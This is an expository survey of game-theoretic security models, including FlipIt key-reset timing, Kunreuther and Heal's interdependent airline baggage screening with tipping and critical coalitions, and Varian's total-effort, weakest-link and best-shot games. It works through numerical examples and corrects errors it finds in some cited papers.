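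Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn proved that the equilibrium probability of keeping the system secure is exactly $L(\alpha^*)$, where

$$\alpha^* = \min_{0 \le s \le 1}\left[\frac{A_1}{D_1 + s\,w_1D_2} + \frac{A_2}{(1-s)\,w_2D_2}\right].$$

Take their values $A_1 = 3$, $A_2 = 1$, $w_1 = 0.8$ and $w_2 = 1$, and let the defender have 2 units of filtering and 6 of analysts' time. If the analysts work only on malware, the system is secure 30% of the time. If they spend about 52% of their time on phishing, this rises to 49%. If they could work only on malware, the defender would need about 3.5 units of filtering to reach 49%.

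This comparison assumes that flexibility doesn't make the analysts less effective against malware. It also assumes that the attacker cannot move money from phishing to malware, so the result is a poor guide to a criminal group that can easily switch methods. For more than two types of attack, Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn proved an upper and a lower bound on the defender's chances. The two bounds were practically identical in a test with five types, but nobody has proved that they are always equal.

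### Taking back control from a hidden attacker

The models so far assume that the defender knows when an attack has succeeded, but a spy who steals a cryptographic key may use it for months before anyone notices. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game over one resource, such as a key, a password or a server. Either side can seize control at any moment by paying for a move, and neither learns who was in control until it moves. The defender moves by resetting the resource, for example by replacing the key or reinstalling the server's software.

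Each player's payoff is

$$\beta_i = \gamma_i - k_i r_i,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the fraction of time that player $i$ has control, $r_i$ is the number of moves it makes per day, and $k_i$ is the cost of a move, measured in days of control.

Suppose a reset costs the defender the value of 10 days of control, and a takeover costs the attacker the value of 30. The defender resets at equal intervals from a random starting date, and the attacker cannot learn the dates. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that the attacker does best never to move if the interval is shorter than $2k_a$, where $k_a$ is the attacker's move cost. Here, the defender can deter the attacker by resetting slightly more often than every 60 days. A takeover comes halfway through the interval on average, so it would bring the attacker less than the 30 days of control needed to cover its cost.

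The defender then always has control and spends a sixth of the resource's value on resets, for a net payoff of about 83% of that value. If the attacker has to choose without knowing how often the defender resets, the defender still resets every 60 days in equilibrium, but the attacker strikes about every 180 days and the defender's payoff falls to 67%. As in the patrol games, the defender does better when the attacker knows the frequency of resets but not their dates.

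An attacker who can predict each reset will strike just after it and keep control for almost the whole interval. To make this unprofitable, the defender must reset more often than every $k_a$ days (30 here) or randomize the timing.

In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues apply the result to a company with 10,000 authentication keys. They assume that stealing all the keys costs \$10,000 and that each is worth \$4 a year to the thief, so the theft pays for itself in three months. Replacing every key slightly more often than that deters even a thief who knows the schedule. This costs about \$4 per key per year and prevents losses they put at \$200. If each key were worth \$40 a year to the thief, the company would have to replace them all about every nine days, at a cost of \$40 per key per year.

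Bowers and colleagues' advice on passwords is more doubtful. They assume that a reset costs \$17 in staff time and that control of an e-mail account is worth \$2 a day. They recommend resetting passwords at random intervals, because fixed 90-day resets give the defender practically no control against an attacker who learns the schedule. If a stolen password costs the attacker \$30, random resets averaging every 15 days make the attacker give up and leave the defender a net \$0.87 a day. If it costs \$8, the best random schedule averages 145 days between resets and leaves the defender only about \$0.12 a day.

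Under NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards for online accounts, services must not make users change passwords periodically, but must force a change if there is evidence of compromise. FlipIt assumes that every reset fully restores control. This is reasonable for a randomly generated key, but a user who changes "Spring26" to "Summer26" may go to the trouble of a reset without shutting the attacker out.

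FlipIt is better suited to deciding how often to replace keys or rebuild virtual machines, which are simulated computers that a company can restore from a clean copy in minutes. Even then, the reset has to remove the attacker. In an example from van Dijk and colleagues, an intruder who used an unknown software flaw stays in control after the defender installs the usual updates and loses it only when someone reinstalls the software.

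The basic game also treats the resource as a single unit. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes an extension, *FlipThem*, that covers several resources. The attacker needs to take all of them in one version and only one in another.

FlipIt is the wrong model when most of the harm happens at the moment of the break-in. van Dijk and colleagues intended it for attackers who want lasting control, not for those with a single mission. If a thief copies a customer database in an hour, resetting the server the next day restores control of the machine, but the thief still has the records.

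## Investing when other organisations' choices affect your risk

A company that resets its own keys and servers can decide alone how safe they will be, but an airline's safety also depends on other airlines, because it carries bags that they have checked in.

Heal and Kunreuther's *Game Theory and Interdependencies* describes how a bomb in a transferred bag destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in December 1988. Terrorists checked in the bag in Malta with an airline that had minimal security. It changed planes at Frankfurt and again at London, where it went aboard the Pan Am flight. Nobody inspected it at either airport, because staff at each assumed that someone had done so in Malta. Airlines seldom had time to screen transferred bags, and El Al was the only one known to do it.

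Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, asked whether airlines in this position would pay for screening voluntarily.

### Two airlines

An airline that does not screen bags has a probability $p$ of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane (its direct risk) and a probability $q$ of loading one that explodes after being transferred to the other airline's plane (the other airline's indirect risk). An explosion costs $L$ and screening costs $c$. Screening removes all danger from the bags an airline checks in itself, but none from the bags transferred to it. One bomb destroys the plane, so a second adds nothing to the loss.

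Take $p = 0.1$, $q = 0.2$, $L = 1000$ and $c = 95$. If both airlines screen, each pays 95 and faces no risk. If only one screens, it pays 95 and still expects to lose $qL = 200$ from the other's bags, for a total of 295. The airline that does not screen expects to lose only $pL = 100$, from its own bags. If neither screens, each expects to lose 100 from its own bags and $(1-p)qL = 180$ from the other's, for a total of 280. The factor $1-p$ appears because a transferred bomb matters only if the airline's own bags have not already destroyed the plane.

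| | Airline B screens | Airline B does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline A screens** | A 95, B 95 | A 295, B 100 |
| **Airline A does not screen** | A 100, B 295 | A 280, B 280 |

If B screens, A should screen as long as $c < pL$, which is 100. If B does not, A should screen only if $c + qL < pL + (1-p)qL$, which simplifies to

$$c < p(1-q)L = 80.$$

Screening is worth less in the second case because it saves A's plane only when no bomb from B would have destroyed it anyway. The cost of screening therefore determines what the two airlines do:

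| Cost of screening | Equilibrium | Choice with the lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | Both screen | Both screen |
| 80 to 100 | Both screen, or neither does | Both screen |
| 100 to 280 | Neither screens | Both screen |
| Above 280 | Neither screens | Neither screens |

When screening costs between 100 and 280, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each airline does better by not screening, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both screened. The two firms that each refused to pay 3 for shared protection were in the same position. Persuasion alone will not help, because an airline that believes the other will screen still prefers not to.

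When screening costs 95, the airlines have a coordination problem instead. Each is willing to screen if it expects the other to do so. If each expects the other not to screen, neither does, and their total cost is 560 instead of 190, a price of anarchy of about 2.9. A credible promise to screen from one airline would be enough to get both to do so.

The range of screening costs that gives two equilibria is $pqL$ wide, so it is very narrow when both probabilities are small. Suppose the loss is 1,000,000, the direct risk is 0.1% and the indirect risk is 0.2%. There are two equilibria only if screening costs between 998 and 1,000, while there is a prisoner's dilemma if it costs between 1,000 and 2,998. Kunreuther and Heal define their probabilities per trip, and the chance of a bomb on any one trip is tiny. With probabilities this small, airlines that fail to screen are much more likely to be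 in a prisoner's dilemma than in a situation where each would screen if the other did.

The two equilibria also depend on the loss happening only once. If each bomb did separate damage, screening would be worth $pL$ to an airline whatever the other did. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004), a more general paper, confirms that investment by one group of airlines can lead the rest to invest only if the losses are at least partly non-additive. This condition fits a plane crash or a bankruptcy better than computer infections, where cleaning up after two usually costs more than cleaning up after one.

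### Ten airlines and ten computers

With $n$ airlines, Kunreuther and Heal assume that a dangerous bag is equally likely to go to any of the others, so each unscreened airline threatens any other one with probability $q/(n-1)$. If nobody else screens, an airline's expected indirect loss is one minus the chance of escaping all $n-1$ of these threats, multiplied by $L$:

$$X = \left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{q}{n-1}\right)^{n-1}\right]L.$$

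The airline screens if $c < p(L - X)$. With ten airlines and the same numbers as before, $X$ is about 183 and the threshold is about 81.7. Kunreuther and Heal's working paper gives a nearly correct threshold of 81.6, but its value of 18.4 for $X$ does not fit the formula. The paper also reverses the inequality for the range with two equilibria. For two airlines, that range should be $p(1-q)L < c < pL$.

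Adding more airlines hardly changes the threshold, which never rises above 81.9. More airlines can pass on dangerous bags, but each sends a smaller share of them to any one airline.

Computer networks are different because a virus can copy itself. One unprotected machine can infect every other machine, so the indirect loss becomes

$$X = \left[1 - (1-q)^{n-1}\right]L.$$

With ten computers, this is about 866 and the threshold falls to about 13.4. With twenty, the threshold is 1.4, and it approaches zero as the network grows. If nobody else in a large network protects their machines, an owner gains almost nothing by protecting theirs, because an infection will arrive from somewhere else.

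In the later version of the paper, Kunreuther and Heal define $q$ for computers as the chance that a machine catches a virus and passes it on, so $q$ cannot be greater than $p$, the chance of catching one at all. With both at 0.1, the threshold for ten computers is about 38.7 instead of 13.4. The threshold still tends to zero as the network grows, but more slowly.

Firms with several divisions can face the same problem as computer owners. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives the example of Barings, a British bank that collapsed because of one trader in its Singapore branch. A division gains little from managing its own risks carefully if another division can bankrupt the whole firm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the same externality in a theorem about underinvestment in financial systems that rely on AI agents.

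### Tipping

Identical firms all make the same choice in equilibrium. If investing is worthwhile for firms with one unprotected neighbour, it must also be worthwhile for that neighbour, because all its neighbours have invested. At a cost of 95, therefore, either all ten airlines screen or none do. The table shows the highest cost a firm will accept, given how many of the other nine have invested.

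| Others already investing | Threshold for an airline | Threshold for a computer owner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 87.4 | 26.2 |
| 6 | 93.5 | 51.2 |
| 7 | 95.6 | 64.0 |
| 8 | 97.8 | 80.0 |
| 9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Suppose nobody screens, and then a regulator or an industry association gets some airlines to start. With six airlines screening, the other four still refuse, because 95 is more than 93.5. Once a seventh joins, the last three all want to screen. This shift from an equilibrium of no investment to one of full investment is called tipping.

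The seven organisations that screen first have to continue until the other three join. At first, each has only six screening partners, so it would save money by stopping. Once all ten are screening, none would gain by stopping.

The number of airlines that must invest in screening before the rest follow depends heavily on its cost. Two airlines would be enough to bring in the other eight if screening cost 85, but nine would have to start if it cost 99. At a cost of 95, nine of the ten computer owners must invest before the last one follows, so tipping, where early investors lead the rest to invest, is of little practical use there.

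### Which firms to persuade

Heal and Kunreuther call a group of firms a critical coalition if its investment would lead all the others to invest. Whether a group qualifies depends on its size and, unless the firms are identical, on which firms are in it.

Their 2004 paper gives an example with three airlines and a loss of 1000. Airlines 1 and 2 are small. Each has a direct risk of 0.1, poses a risk of 0.1 to each of the others, and would pay 85 for screening. Airline 3 has a direct risk of 0.2, poses a risk of 0.3 to each of the others, and would pay 200.

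If nobody screens, a small airline's threshold is $100 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 = 63$, so it refuses to pay 85 to screen. Airline 3's threshold is $200 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 162$, so it refuses to pay 200. If airline 3 screens, each small airline's threshold rises to at least 90, so both screen too, and airline 3's own investment exactly breaks even. Airline 3 is therefore a critical coalition by itself.

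Each small airline's expected cost would fall from 433 when nobody screens to 85 when everybody does. A payment of only 38 would make screening worthwhile for Airline 3 even if nobody follows, so the other two could easily afford it.

With slightly different costs, the airlines follow one at a time. If airline 2 had to pay 95 for screening, it would not start just because airline 3 had. But airline 1 would, and that would raise airline 2's threshold to 100, so airline 2 would then start screening too. Heal and Kunreuther call this a cascade.

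They conclude that, if each firm poses the same risk to all the others, the smallest critical coalition consists of the firms that create the largest externalities. Those firms are a sensible place to start, but a firm's own costs also matter. A firm whose cost of investing exceeds its expected direct loss will not choose to invest even if all the others do, so any critical coalition must include it, however few bags it transfers.

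Such firms can also reach an equilibrium in which only some of them invest. In the two-airline example, an airline whose screening cost is 105 never screens, while one whose cost is 75 always does.

Heal and Kunreuther also claim that the smallest critical coalition is the cheapest one to persuade, and they repeat this in the published version, *Modeling Interdependent Risks* (2007). Their proof shows only that the cheapest coalition has no unnecessary members. A larger coalition can be cheaper. Suppose screening in the three-airline example costs 75 for each small airline and 199 for airline 3. Airline 3 can still tip the others, and persuading it costs 37. Persuading the two small airlines costs only 12 each, or 24 in total. Once both are screening, airline 3 will screen too, because its threshold is then 200, just above its cost. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore compare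 the cost of persuading several coalitions instead of automatically targeting the biggest firms.

### Why vaccination differs from baggage screening

An airline that screens only the bags it checks in itself has partial protection, because a bag transferred from another airline can still contain a bomb. Heal and Kunreuther distinguish this from complete protection, where an investor can neither be harmed by others nor harm them. A perfect vaccine gives complete protection, as does also screening every transferred bag.

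Suppose the two airlines could buy complete protection, with $p = 0.1$, $q = 0.2$ and $L = 1000$ as before. If B buys nothing, protection saves A 280. If B protects itself, A faces only its direct risk, so protection saves it 100. B's investment therefore makes A less willing to invest, whereas with partial protection it made A more willing.

At a cost of 150, exactly one of the two buys protection and the other free rides. The same happens with a perfect vaccine. Vaccination is attractive when nobody else is vaccinated, because the danger of infection is high. Once everyone else is vaccinated, the only remaining danger is infection from a source other than people, such as cholera bacteria in water. Some people therefore choose vaccination and others do not, even if they are all identical. Tipping does not occur, because each new vaccination gives the remaining people less reason to get vaccinated.

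Heal and Kunreuther say that making the second person get vaccinated would lower the total cost in this case, but their payoff table implies the opposite. When vaccination costs 150, the total is 250 if one person is vaccinated and 300 if both are. Underinvestment occurs only at higher prices. When vaccination costs between 280 and 460, neither person buys it, although the total would be lower if one did.

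Another class of investments produces something others can use. Heal and Kunreuther give the example of research. Suppose two companies could each pay 40 to look for a fix to the same software flaw, with a 50% chance of finding one, and a fix is worth 100 to each. A company working alone expects a benefit of 50, so it would pay. If the other company is already looking, a second search helps only when the first fails, so it is worth only 25, less than its cost of 40. One company therefore does the research while the other waits, and tipping is again impossible.

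Few security products fit neatly into partial or complete protection. Let $\alpha$ be the share of transferred danger that still gets through after a firm invests. If the other firm does not invest, the highest cost worth paying is

$$pL + (1 - p - \alpha)qL.$$

If the other firm does invest, it is $pL$, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

| Transferred danger that still gets through | Threshold if the other firm does not invest | Threshold if it does |
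|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 100 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 180 | 100 |
| 0% | 280 | 100 |

Heal and Kunreuther (2005) point out in *The Vaccination Game* that an imperfect vaccine can turn the vaccination game into one that resembles baggage screening, where tipping is possible. In this example, however, tipping is possible only if protection stops less than 10% of transferred attacks. In general, the share it stops must be smaller than the direct risk $p$, so if $p$ is 1%, a measure that stops even 2% of transferred attacks rules out tipping between two firms.

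Whether a company's security spending encourages or discourages spending by its partners therefore depends on what it buys. A firewall between the company and the Internet does not stop a virus that arrives over a trusted connection from a supplier, so it resembles baggage screening. A software update that fixes the flaw the virus uses works wherever the virus comes from, so it is closer to a vaccine.

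### Finding the equilibria, and a test on air-travel data

When many firms differ from one another, it is not obvious which will invest. Kearns and Ortiz's *Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games* gives a quick way to find one equilibrium of the baggage model. In this model, a firm is most willing to invest when all the others do and least willing when none do. The algorithm first checks whether all firms investing or none investing is an equilibrium. If neither is, some firms have a choice that is best whatever the others do. The algorithm fixes those choices and repeats the check on the remaining firms. The number of steps grows only with the square of the number of firms.

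Finding every equilibrium, including those in which some firms randomise, is harder. Kearns and Ortiz solved this for the case in which each firm poses the same risk to all the others, though that risk may differ from firm to firm. Firms with the lowest ratio of cost to expected direct loss, $c/(pL)$, are the most willing to invest. Their algorithm ranks firms by this ratio and again by a measure that also accounts for the risk each firm poses, so it has to test only $n(n+3)/2 + 1$ ways of dividing the firms into investors, non-investors and those that randomise. For ten firms, that is 66 of the 59,049 possible divisions.

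The method stops working when firms pose a risk to some partners and none to others. If the choices of a few firms are fixed, it is then NP-complete to decide whether the other firms can make choices that produce an equilibrium, even if each firm can pass risk to at most three others. An analyst with a realistic network can usually find an equilibrium but may not know how many other equilibria exist.

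Kearns and Ortiz then applied the model to 35,362 flight reservations involving 122 airlines, all made on a single day in August 2002. They used the number of passengers changing from one airline to another to estimate how many bags moved between them. Each simulated airline started with a random level of investment and gradually adjusted it in whichever direction reduced its expected cost.

In Kearns and Ortiz's simulation, the smaller airlines soon invested fully, while the 13 largest stopped investing because they received so many bags from other airlines that screening their own helped them little. The simulation reached an equilibrium in which some airlines invested fully and the rest not at all. When Kearns and Ortiz forced the three largest to invest, all the others ended up investing too, whatever their starting levels of investment.

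This experiment uses a real transfer pattern with assumed risks and costs. Kearns and Ortiz gave every airline a direct risk of 1% and set the cost of screening at 0.9% of the loss from an explosion. With those numbers, an airline refuses to screen only if its chance of losing a plane to a transferred bag is above 10%.

They acknowledge that a direct risk of 1% is probably far too high. The size of the numbers matters, although they say that only the relationship between them does. If all the probabilities and the cost were a hundred times smaller, no airline's indirect risk could be above 1%, and every airline would screen without persuasion. The experiment is good evidence that a few large airlines can have great influence through the bags they transfer, but it does not show that three real airlines could have tipped the industry in 2002.

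### When the attacker chooses whom to attack

The baggage model treats the chance of an attack as fixed, but terrorists can look for the airline with the weakest security. Heal and Kunreuther account for this by letting the risk to unprotected airlines rise as more of the others invest. Tipping is then easier, since an airline that does not invest becomes a more attractive target.

Easier tipping can leave everyone worse off. Suppose a burglar robs one of ten identical houses at random, the loss is 1,000 and an alarm costs 150. Each household expects to lose 100, so nobody buys an alarm. If four households buy alarms and put up signs, the burglar chooses among the other six. Each of those now expects to lose about 167, so they buy alarms too. The ten households then pay 1,500 in total to prevent a loss of 1,000. Full investment is always the better of the two equilibria in the baggage model,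 but it is the worse one here because most of the benefit of each alarm comes from sending the burglar to another house.

*Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz) treats the attacker as a player in the game. The attacker attacks one target or none, and gains whatever the defenders lose, minus the cost of the attack. An attack on an unprotected target may succeed there or move on to one of its partners.

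Under Chan and colleagues' assumptions, no set of fixed choices is an equilibrium, as in the inspection game. They found a fast way to compute every equilibrium when investment gives no protection against transferred attacks.

An organisation in that version invests only if its own chance of being the target is high enough, and its partners' investments do not directly affect the decision. Because there is only one attack, a direct attack and a transferred one cannot both happen, so the cause of tipping in the baggage model is absent.

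Suppose an attack on an unprotected organisation has a 50% chance of succeeding there and a 40% chance of succeeding at one of its partners. Each success costs the victim 1000, protection costs 60 and an attack costs the attacker 90. An organisation will invest in protection if its chance of being the target is above 12%, because at 12% its expected loss from being targeted equals the cost of protection ($0.12 \times 0.5 \times 1000 = 60$).

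Having more potential victims makes each organisation feel safer and leaves the group worse off. With eight identical organisations, each invests with probability 90% in equilibrium, while the attacker targets each with probability 12% and stays away with probability 4%. With ten, nobody invests. The attacker always attacks, but each organisation has only a 10% chance of being the target and prefers to take the risk. Their expected losses total 900, more than the 600 it would cost to protect all ten.

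When the organisations differ, those that could do the most harm to their partners tend to invest more. They do this to protect themselves, not their partners, because an attacker who cares about total damage would otherwise target them. A strategic attacker can therefore offset part of the externality that causes underinvestment in the baggage model.

Chan and colleagues also simulated attacks on a map of about 27,000 networks in the Internet, this time assuming that security blocks nearly all transferred attacks. With one set of invented costs and risks, no network invested in any equilibrium they found. The attacker mostly chose among about 1,000 networks with few connections, so the risk to each was small. When they drew costs and risks at random, many networks invested with some probability. Although the map is real, the results depend too much on the invented numbers to predict which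 networks an attacker would choose.

Models that allow only one attack also restrict the attacker heavily. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (2025) models a longer conflict, in which both sides act repeatedly and their actions change which machines are compromised.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The baggage model allows only two choices, to invest or not. Real organisations can usually spend a little more or a little less, and this can remove the second equilibrium. Suppose each of the two original airlines can screen any fraction $e$ of its bags, at a cost of $95e^2$, so that the last bags are the most expensive to screen. If the other airline screens a fraction $e'$, the best response is

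$$e = \frac{pL\,[1 - q(1-e')]}{2 \times 95}.$$

In the only equilibrium, both airlines screen about 47% of their bags, at an expected total cost of 174 each. If both screened every bag, the cost would be 95 each. The airlines still underinvest, but there is no longer a better equilibrium to tip into. Getting them to screen more would take a lasting change in their incentives, such as a tax or a rule.

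However, if the cost rose in proportion to the fraction screened, each airline would still choose all or nothing. Before relying on tipping, an analyst should therefore check that the decision is close to yes or no, as when a company decides whether to buy a scanning system. *BRAID* (2026) covers games in which players can choose any level of effort, with both kinds of cost, and trains a neural network to estimate the equilibrium directly from the details of the game.

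Another assumption is that screening finds every bomb in the bags an airline checks in. Relaxing it can change which kind of equilibrium the airlines are in, although the same kinds remain possible and Kearns and Ortiz say it has "no qualitative effect". Suppose screening misses a fifth of all bombs. The range of screening costs with two equilibria then moves from 80–100 down to about 64–77. At a cost of 95, neither airline will screen even if the other does, although screening by both would cut each airline's expected cost from 280 to 154. The coordination problem has become a prisoner's dilemma, so one airline's promise to screen is no longer enough to make the other screen.

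The model also assumes that danger passes from one firm to another only once. This fits the bomb on Pan Am 103, which changed planes twice but moved between airlines only once. Chan and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable for deliberate attacks because an attacker with no fixed target has little reason to plan a complicated route through several organisations. The assumption fits worms poorly because they keep spreading without a plan. A company can catch an infection that began with a supplier's supplier, so counting only its direct partners will underestimate its risk.

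## Telling how security depends on everyone's effort

In the baggage model, each airline defends its own planes, but a bag transferred from a partner with weak security can still endanger them. Organisations can also share a single defence. How well it works may depend on their total effort, on whoever does least, or on whoever does most.

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses city walls to explain the difference. If the strength of one wall depends on the combined work of all its builders, security depends on total effort. If attackers can climb over the lowest point, it depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the best shot. Let $x_i$ be the effort of participant $i$. The effort that counts, $F$, is then

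$$\text{total effort: } F = \sum_i x_i, \qquad \text{weakest link: } F = \min_i x_i, \qquad \text{best shot: } F = \max_i x_i.$$

The system works with probability $P(F)$, which rises with $F$, though each extra unit of $F$ adds less than the one before. A participant who gains $v_i$ when the system works and pays $c_i$ per unit of effort $x_i$ has the payoff $P(F)v_i - c_i x_i$.

Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, give examples from computing. When many machines each supply part of a download, its speed depends on their total effort, so an attacker trying to slow it has to overcome all of them together. A company's outer defences are often a weakest-link system, because an intruder who guesses one poor password can then attack the rest of the network. A network built to resist censorship is a best-shot system, because a document stays available as long as one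 machine with a copy survives.

### The same five firms in each system

Suppose five firms each lose 10 if there is a breach, the probability of a breach is $e^{-F}$, and effort costs 1 per unit. Under total effort, $F$ is the firms' total spending. One more unit reduces a firm's own expected loss by $10e^{-F}$, so firms stop spending when this equals 1, at $F = \ln 10 \approx 2.30$. The probability of a breach is then 10%, the firms' combined expected loss is 5, and their total cost, including effort, is 7.30.

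But the same unit reduces the expected loss of the whole group by $50e^{-F}$. The social optimum is therefore $F = \ln 50 \approx 3.91$, which cuts the probability of a breach to 2% and the total cost to 4.91. The price of anarchy is about 1.49.

| | Equilibrium spending | Total cost | Optimal spending | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 2.30 between them | 7.30 | 3.91 between them | 4.91 |
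| Best shot | 2.30 by one firm | 7.30 | 3.91 by one firm | 4.91 |
| Weakest link | The same amount each, from 0 to 2.30 | 50.00 to 16.51 | 2.30 each | 16.51 |

The weakest-link system is expensive even at its best because all five firms have to pay for the same level of protection. This is also why its optimal breach probability is 10%, compared with only 2% in the other two systems.

### Total effort: the keenest participant pays

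With identical firms, any way of dividing the 2.30 is an equilibrium. Varian shows that if the firms differ, the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the spending and the rest free ride. If one of the five would lose 20 instead of 10, it would keep spending until the total reached $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$. The others want a total of only 2.30, so they spend nothing.

A bank with a lot to lose from a flaw in shared software may end up paying to find it, even if the software's supplier could find it at half the cost. The social optimum would give the whole job to whoever can do it most cheaply.

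Adding identical firms does not change their total spending in equilibrium, but it raises the spending that would minimize their total cost. Twenty firms would still spend 2.30 between them, for a total cost of 22.30. Spending 5.30 would reduce that cost to its minimum of 6.30.

Grossklags and colleagues use the average effort instead of the sum to represent an attacker who has to take over most of a network one machine at a time. Each participant's effort then counts for less as the network grows. If a firm's expected loss is 10 and full protection costs 4, protecting itself saves the firm 5 in a network of two but only 3.33 in a network of three, which is less than the protection costs.

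When security depends on total effort, it can be lower if participants invest in turn than if they invest at the same time. Suppose firm A would lose 10 in a breach and firm B would lose 20. If they choose at the same time, B spends 3.00 and the probability of a breach is 5%. If B goes first, it can spend nothing and leave A to spend 2.30. The probability of a breach doubles to 10%, but B's expected cost falls from 4 to 2. Varian therefore advises letting the participant with the lower benefit-cost ratio move first. Here that is A, which would spend nothing, and B would still spend 3.00.

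### Weakest link: nobody wants to do more than the others

In a weakest-link system, a firm wastes money if it spends more on security than the least careful participant. If all five firms spend nothing, each expects to lose 10, and none gains by being the only one to spend. If all spend 2.30, each has a total cost of 3.30, and none gains by cutting back. Moving from the worse equilibrium to the better one requires four of the five firms to raise their spending, because the fifth will match them only if it is the last one holding the group back.

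Varian thinks the better equilibrium is the likely one, since everybody prefers it. If two firms choose their spending in turn, they are certain to reach it, because the first can spend 2.30 knowing that the second will match it.

Even the best equilibrium can provide poor security when the firms differ. If one of the five has only 2 to lose, it will spend no more than $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and the probability of a breach will be at least 50% for everyone. A larger group is more likely to include such a firm, so weakest-link systems tend to become less reliable as they grow. Total-effort systems, by contrast, tend to become more reliable because a larger group is more likely to include a firm with low protection costs.

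### Best shot: somebody has to do it, but who?

Only one participant needs to invest in a best-shot system, and it may not be the one with the highest benefit-cost ratio. Varian treats this case as equivalent to total effort, where that ratio determines who pays, but the example of A and B shows a difference. If A is already spending 2.30, B expects to lose 2. Under total effort B could add 0.70, but under best shot it would have to spend the full 3.00 itself, for a total cost of 4 including its remaining expected loss. B therefore free rides, so A paying alone is also an equilibrium. B would take over only if it had about 49 or more to lose.

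In the best shot game, the payoffs used by Grossklags and colleagues allow an equilibrium in which one player protects and the rest do nothing. Grossklags and colleagues say that no equilibrium includes protection, because players who choose at the same time will keep switching between all protecting and all free riding. The main problem is deciding who will protect, which gets harder as the group grows.

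*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that free riding can make a system with more backups less reliable. Suppose several employees can each make a check that costs them 1 and saves everybody a loss of 10. If they cannot coordinate and all randomise in the same way, each must be indifferent between checking and not checking, which requires a 10% chance that none of the others checks. The chance that nobody checks is then 1% with two employees and 7.7% with ten. Giving one person the job would reduce that chance to zero.

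### Protecting the system or limiting your own loss

Participants who do not trust one another can also use what Grossklags and colleagues call self-insurance, which works whatever the others do. Self-insurance, such as keeping backups, reduces the harm from a successful attack, whereas protection, such as a firewall, makes a successful attack less likely. The organisation reduces the damage itself instead of paying an insurer to cover it.

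Let $p$ be the probability of an attack and $L$ the loss it would cause. A player chooses a level of protection $e$ and a level of self-insurance $s$, both between 0 and 1. If full protection costs $b$ and full self-insurance costs $c$, the player's expected cost is

$$pL(1-s)(1-H) + be + cs,$$

where $H$ is the average, the lowest or the highest level of protection in the group.

In a weakest-link system, suppose each firm expects to lose $pL = 10$ without protection or backups, full protection costs $b = 4$, and full backups cost $c = 6$. If every firm protects fully, each pays 4. If one firm protects at only 50%, the best level of protection for the others is also 50%, which costs each of them 2 for protection and 5 in expected losses. Backups cost less than this total of 7, so the other firms switch to backups. They keep protecting only if the least protected firm stays above two thirds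 of full protection.

Grossklags and colleagues say that in a large group, "the slightest rumor" that somebody may drop out is enough to make everyone switch to self-insurance. If each firm has a 1% chance of dropping its protection entirely, protection is still the cheaper option for a firm in a group of five, with an expected cost of about 4.39, but self-insurance becomes cheaper once the group has 24 members.

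Backups are little help against theft of customer records, because restoring the files does not get the stolen copies back. Firms worried about theft may therefore have no cheap way to protect themselves from other members' poor security in a weakest-link system.

### When attackers choose the least protected

In a weakest-link system, one participant's neglect harms everybody, whereas in what Grossklags and colleagues call the weakest-target game, it harms only that participant. For example, a criminal who wants computers to send spam takes over the machines that are easiest to break into and ignores the rest.

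If the attacker always succeeds against the least protected firm, no set of fixed choices is an equilibrium. The least protected firm can avoid the attack by spending slightly more than the next one, which then has the same reason to spend more. When protection gets too expensive, some firm will do better to give it up and rely on backups. The others can then cut their protection to almost nothing, and the firms start outspending each other again.

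In equilibrium, the firms therefore randomise. Suppose there are ten firms, with $pL = 10$ and $c = 6$ as before, but with $b = 8$. Each firm sometimes chooses full self-insurance, which costs 6, and every other option it sometimes chooses must have the same expected cost. Each firm therefore pays 6 on average, and the group pays 60. If one firm relied on backups alone and the other nine bought just enough protection to be less attractive targets, the group would pay only slightly more than 6.

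Unlike free riders, who spend too little on protection, the firms in this game spend too much. Grossklags and colleagues suggest that a group could use a honeypot, a decoy computer designed to attract attackers, instead of sacrificing one of its members. The large saving depends on the attacker stopping at the decoy, because an attacker who moves on to the next machine will find ten firms with almost no protection.

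The race can also end if full protection always stops the attack, as a software update might when the attacker relies on one known flaw. In that case, everyone protecting fully is an equilibrium if full protection costs no more than full self-insurance.

### Visible alarms and hidden trackers

A precaution is more likely to push attacks onto others if attackers can see it. In the earlier example of ten houses, the alarms sent the burglar elsewhere because their owners put up signs. Kunreuther and Heal point out that if owners tell only the police about their alarms, burglars don't know which houses to avoid. The alarms may then make burglary less attractive throughout the area.

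Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt tested this idea on cars in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*. They studied Lojack, a small radio transmitter hidden in a car that police can switch on remotely after a theft. Thieves in the United States could not tell which cars had one. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), police recovered 95% of stolen cars with Lojack, compared with about 60% of all stolen cars. The average loss per theft was about $1,000 with Lojack and $4,000 without it.

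Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three Lojacks installed in central cities prevented one car theft a year. A car with Lojack was no less likely to be stolen than any other car, and owners and their insurers received less than 10% of the total benefit, which leaves a strong incentive to free ride. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of one more Lojack was as much as 15 times its cost. The summary also reports that car theft in Boston fell by 50% after Lojack arrived, but this is weaker evidence because a before-and-after comparison does not rule out other causes.

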